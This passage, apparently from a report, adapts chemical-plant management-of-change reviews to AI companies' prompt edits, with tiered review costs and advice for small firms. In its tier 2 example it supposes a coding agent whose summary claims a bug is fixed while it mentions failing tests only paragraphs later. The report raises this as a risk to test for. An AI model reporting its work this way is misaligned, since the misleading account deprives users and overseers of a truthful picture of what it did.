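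The Chemical Safety Board's recommendation to review such changes came from its investigation of the explosions at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. CSB says workers were restarting a unit when a distillation tower overfilled with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a vent stack because the drum below the stack released straight into the air instead of to a flare. Supervisors had known that the instrument measuring the tower's level was faulty, but they signed off equipment checks that nobody had done, so a new form would have done little good there. CSB thought the false sign-offs showed how much pressure there was to keep producing.

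CSB wanted OSHA to amend its standard. OSHA instead sent its regional offices a memorandum, dated March 31, 2009, explaining how the existing standard applied. In the memorandum, *Management of Organizational Change*, the head of OSHA's enforcement programs told inspectors that a merger, reorganization, staffing change or budget cut needs an MOC review if it changes a covered process's chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities, or if the employer could reasonably expect it to (Fairfax, 2009).

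Fairfax gives two examples of changes that need a review. If a plant cuts the number of operators, those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures, so the employer has to review the cut and perhaps rewrite the procedures. The smaller crew must be able to run the process safely in an emergency as well as on a normal day. If a plant cuts its maintenance budget and therefore inspects equipment less often, the employer has to review that change to the inspection procedure. Replacing corporate or administrative staff whose work has nothing to do with operations or maintenance does not require a review.

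Only 44% of the plants in Keren's 2001 survey applied MOC to organizational changes. Laughland found in 2018 that companies still handled these changes less thoroughly than equipment changes, often because they saw them as a matter for the personnel department. *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope*, a list produced with an OSHA grant, goes further than Fairfax. It includes the rotation of plant managers, the amount of overtime a plant permits, and revisions to the MOC procedure itself.

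Fairfax's test, whether the people who remain can still carry out the procedure as written, suits AI companies well. They probably can if someone in marketing resigns, but they can't if the only clinician who reviews a health chatbot's prompts resigns, even though no prompt has changed.

A company can lose reviewers even when no employees leave. In July 2026, Anthropic cut the guaranteed readership of its full Risk Reports to 200 employees, which allowed fewer people to see the complete text and notice mistakes. In an MOC review, the reviewers would have asked who the 200 are. If they include a biologist with time to read the section on weapons, the loss may be small. A smaller number of specialists would be better than 200 managers who skim the summary.

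Departures could do more damage because some safety documents depend on very few people. Claude's constitution, for example, has two lead authors. OpenAI's Model Spec is less vulnerable because it has dozens of contributors. When an author leaves, the company may lose the reasons for the wording, including which alternatives the author tried and rejected. The next editor may then simplify a sentence and unknowingly restore a version that failed.

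A review before such a departure could be short. The person leaving would work with their manager to list the documents they maintain, the edits only they can approve, their open temporary changes and any unfinished safety actions. Each item would get a new owner. Laughland found that companies often forget to hand over unfinished actions, and Fairfax told inspectors to consider a citation when an employer identifies a hazard in a review but doesn't act on it in time. Until there is a qualified successor, the release software should block edits that need the departing person's approval. Laughland suspects that some plants have responded to the loss of experienced staff by requiring more signatures, which adds delay without replacing the expertise.

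### A three-tier scheme

Abrahamson (2012), a consultant to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, suggests basing the depth of review on the hazard (low or high) and the change (minor or significant). If the hazard is low and the change is minor, a basic checklist is enough. If only the hazard is high or only the change is significant, reviewers use a longer checklist and ask "what if" questions. If the hazard is high and the change is significant, they carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) or an equivalent.

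People judge the hazard and significance of a change differently. Operational Sustainability warns that one assessor may demand a HAZOP for a change that another would approve without one. An AI company should therefore define "high hazard" and "significant change". For a coding agent, the hazard could count as high if the edit concerns security, personal data or any action that the user can't reverse. The change could count as significant if it adds or removes an instruction, or alters the meaning or authority of one. Anyone could move an edit up a tier, but only the safety lead could move it down.

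The table applies the scheme to three edits to a coding agent's system prompt. The hours are illustrative, cover only staff time, and are based on a company that already has a test suite.

| | Spelling correction | New instruction | Weaker safety default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | "recieve" becomes "receive" | "Begin your final message with a one-sentence summary" | The agent no longer asks before it deletes files |
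| Hazard / significance | Low / low | Low / high | High / high |
| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reviewers | One colleague | An eval engineer and someone who reads user complaints | Those two, plus a security engineer, a support engineer and someone trained in hazard analysis |
| Tests | Old and new text on the same tasks, with automatic scoring | The same, plus a count of summaries that leave out a failed test | The full safety suite, plus tasks in which deleting the obvious file destroys unsaved work |
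| Approver | The same colleague | The product lead | A senior executive, with the safety lead's written agreement |
| Release | To everyone | To 10% of users for two days | To 1%, then 10%, with someone reading the sessions at each stage |
| Illustrative hours | 0.5 | 10 | 90 |

The spelling correction needs no meeting, but it still gets a test because it changes the characters the model receives. One colleague can both review and approve it, since edits that need different people for those jobs belong in the other tiers. If the old and new versions give noticeably different results, the edit moves up to tier 2.

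The new instruction looks harmless, but its reviewers can usefully ask what happens if the user reads only the summary. An agent might write "Fixed the login bug" and mention two paragraphs later that three tests still fail. The 10 hours consist of 3 for the author, 3 for the two reviewers together, 3.5 for writing the extra test and reading the results, and half an hour for the approver.

The weaker default requires a guide-word session, which might take each of the five reviewers 6 hours, including preparation. Testing takes another 30 hours and watching the rollout takes 16. The author spends 10 hours, and the executive and the safety lead spend 4 between them, bringing the total to 90. During this work, the team may discover that users mainly dislike being asked about temporary files. The company could then let the agent delete files it created itself but still require it to ask before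 deleting any others, which would reduce safety much less than the weaker default.

Tiers also reduce the number of staff a company needs. Suppose the company makes 500 edits a quarter, as many as Irving, with 400 in tier 1, 90 in tier 2 and 10 in tier 3. At these rates, the edits would take 200 + 900 + 900 = 2,000 hours, or about four full-time employees. Sending every edit through tier 3 would take 45,000 hours, or about 90 employees. A company would not hire that many people for this work, so it would end up with Clarke's backlogs.

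Authors will be tempted to describe their edits as minor, or to split a large edit into several small ones. A quarterly audit of 20 random tier 1 edits would catch some of these cases. The company should also make one person responsible for the whole scheme, as OSHA suggests in its summary of CCPS guidance, so that someone notices if six months pass without a tier 3 edit.

Staff outside the review also need to hear about changes. Abrahamson would use an email with a read receipt for about 80% of changes, a presentation for about 10%, and a class with a test for about 1%. The support team should get a presentation on the weaker default, since they will take the calls about missing files.

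### What a small firm can manage

A four-person firm might write prompts for another company's model and sell the result to dental clinics as a booking assistant. It can't change the model or stop the supplier from retiring it. AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change* accepts that companies with lower risks may rely on a general policy and on trained key employees who apply it informally. Four people can manage that, and it is a reasonable approach if the product really is low-risk.

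The firm can manage the first four controls. It can keep its prompts in free version control software, ask for a dated version of the model instead of a name that the supplier may redirect, and write 200 test requests in about a week. A set that small will catch only large or frequent faults. Running it every night would also give some warning if the supplier changed something. For a staged rollout, the firm can try each new prompt at one friendly clinic before sending it to the rest. It can record temporary patches in a shared calendar, each with an owner and an end date.

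A second person can approve changes, but not very independently, because all four want the same sale. The client can help, because a clinic manager who agrees in writing to a new instruction has different interests from the author and knows the patients.

Review is the main problem for a firm of four. AIChE advises against do-it-yourself reviews, even for small changes, and wants skilled specialists for every aspect of them. The firm doesn't have those specialists, but it could pay a dentist for two hours whenever an edit concerns pain, bleeding or medicines. It would be cheaper to have the assistant pass every clinical question to the clinic's staff, which would remove most of the edits that need a tier 3 review. If the firm can't afford to review a feature, it should leave the feature out.

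For an audit, two small firms could swap prompts and records for half a day every six months, under a confidentiality agreement. Each would check that the other's live prompts match the approved ones and that old patches have been removed. Apart from the initial work, the whole arrangement might take the firm a day or two a month, which is again an illustrative figure. The main weakness is its dependence on a few staff. If one person resigns from a four-person firm, it may lose the only employee who knows why the prompt tells the assistant never to offer appointments on the first Monday of the month.
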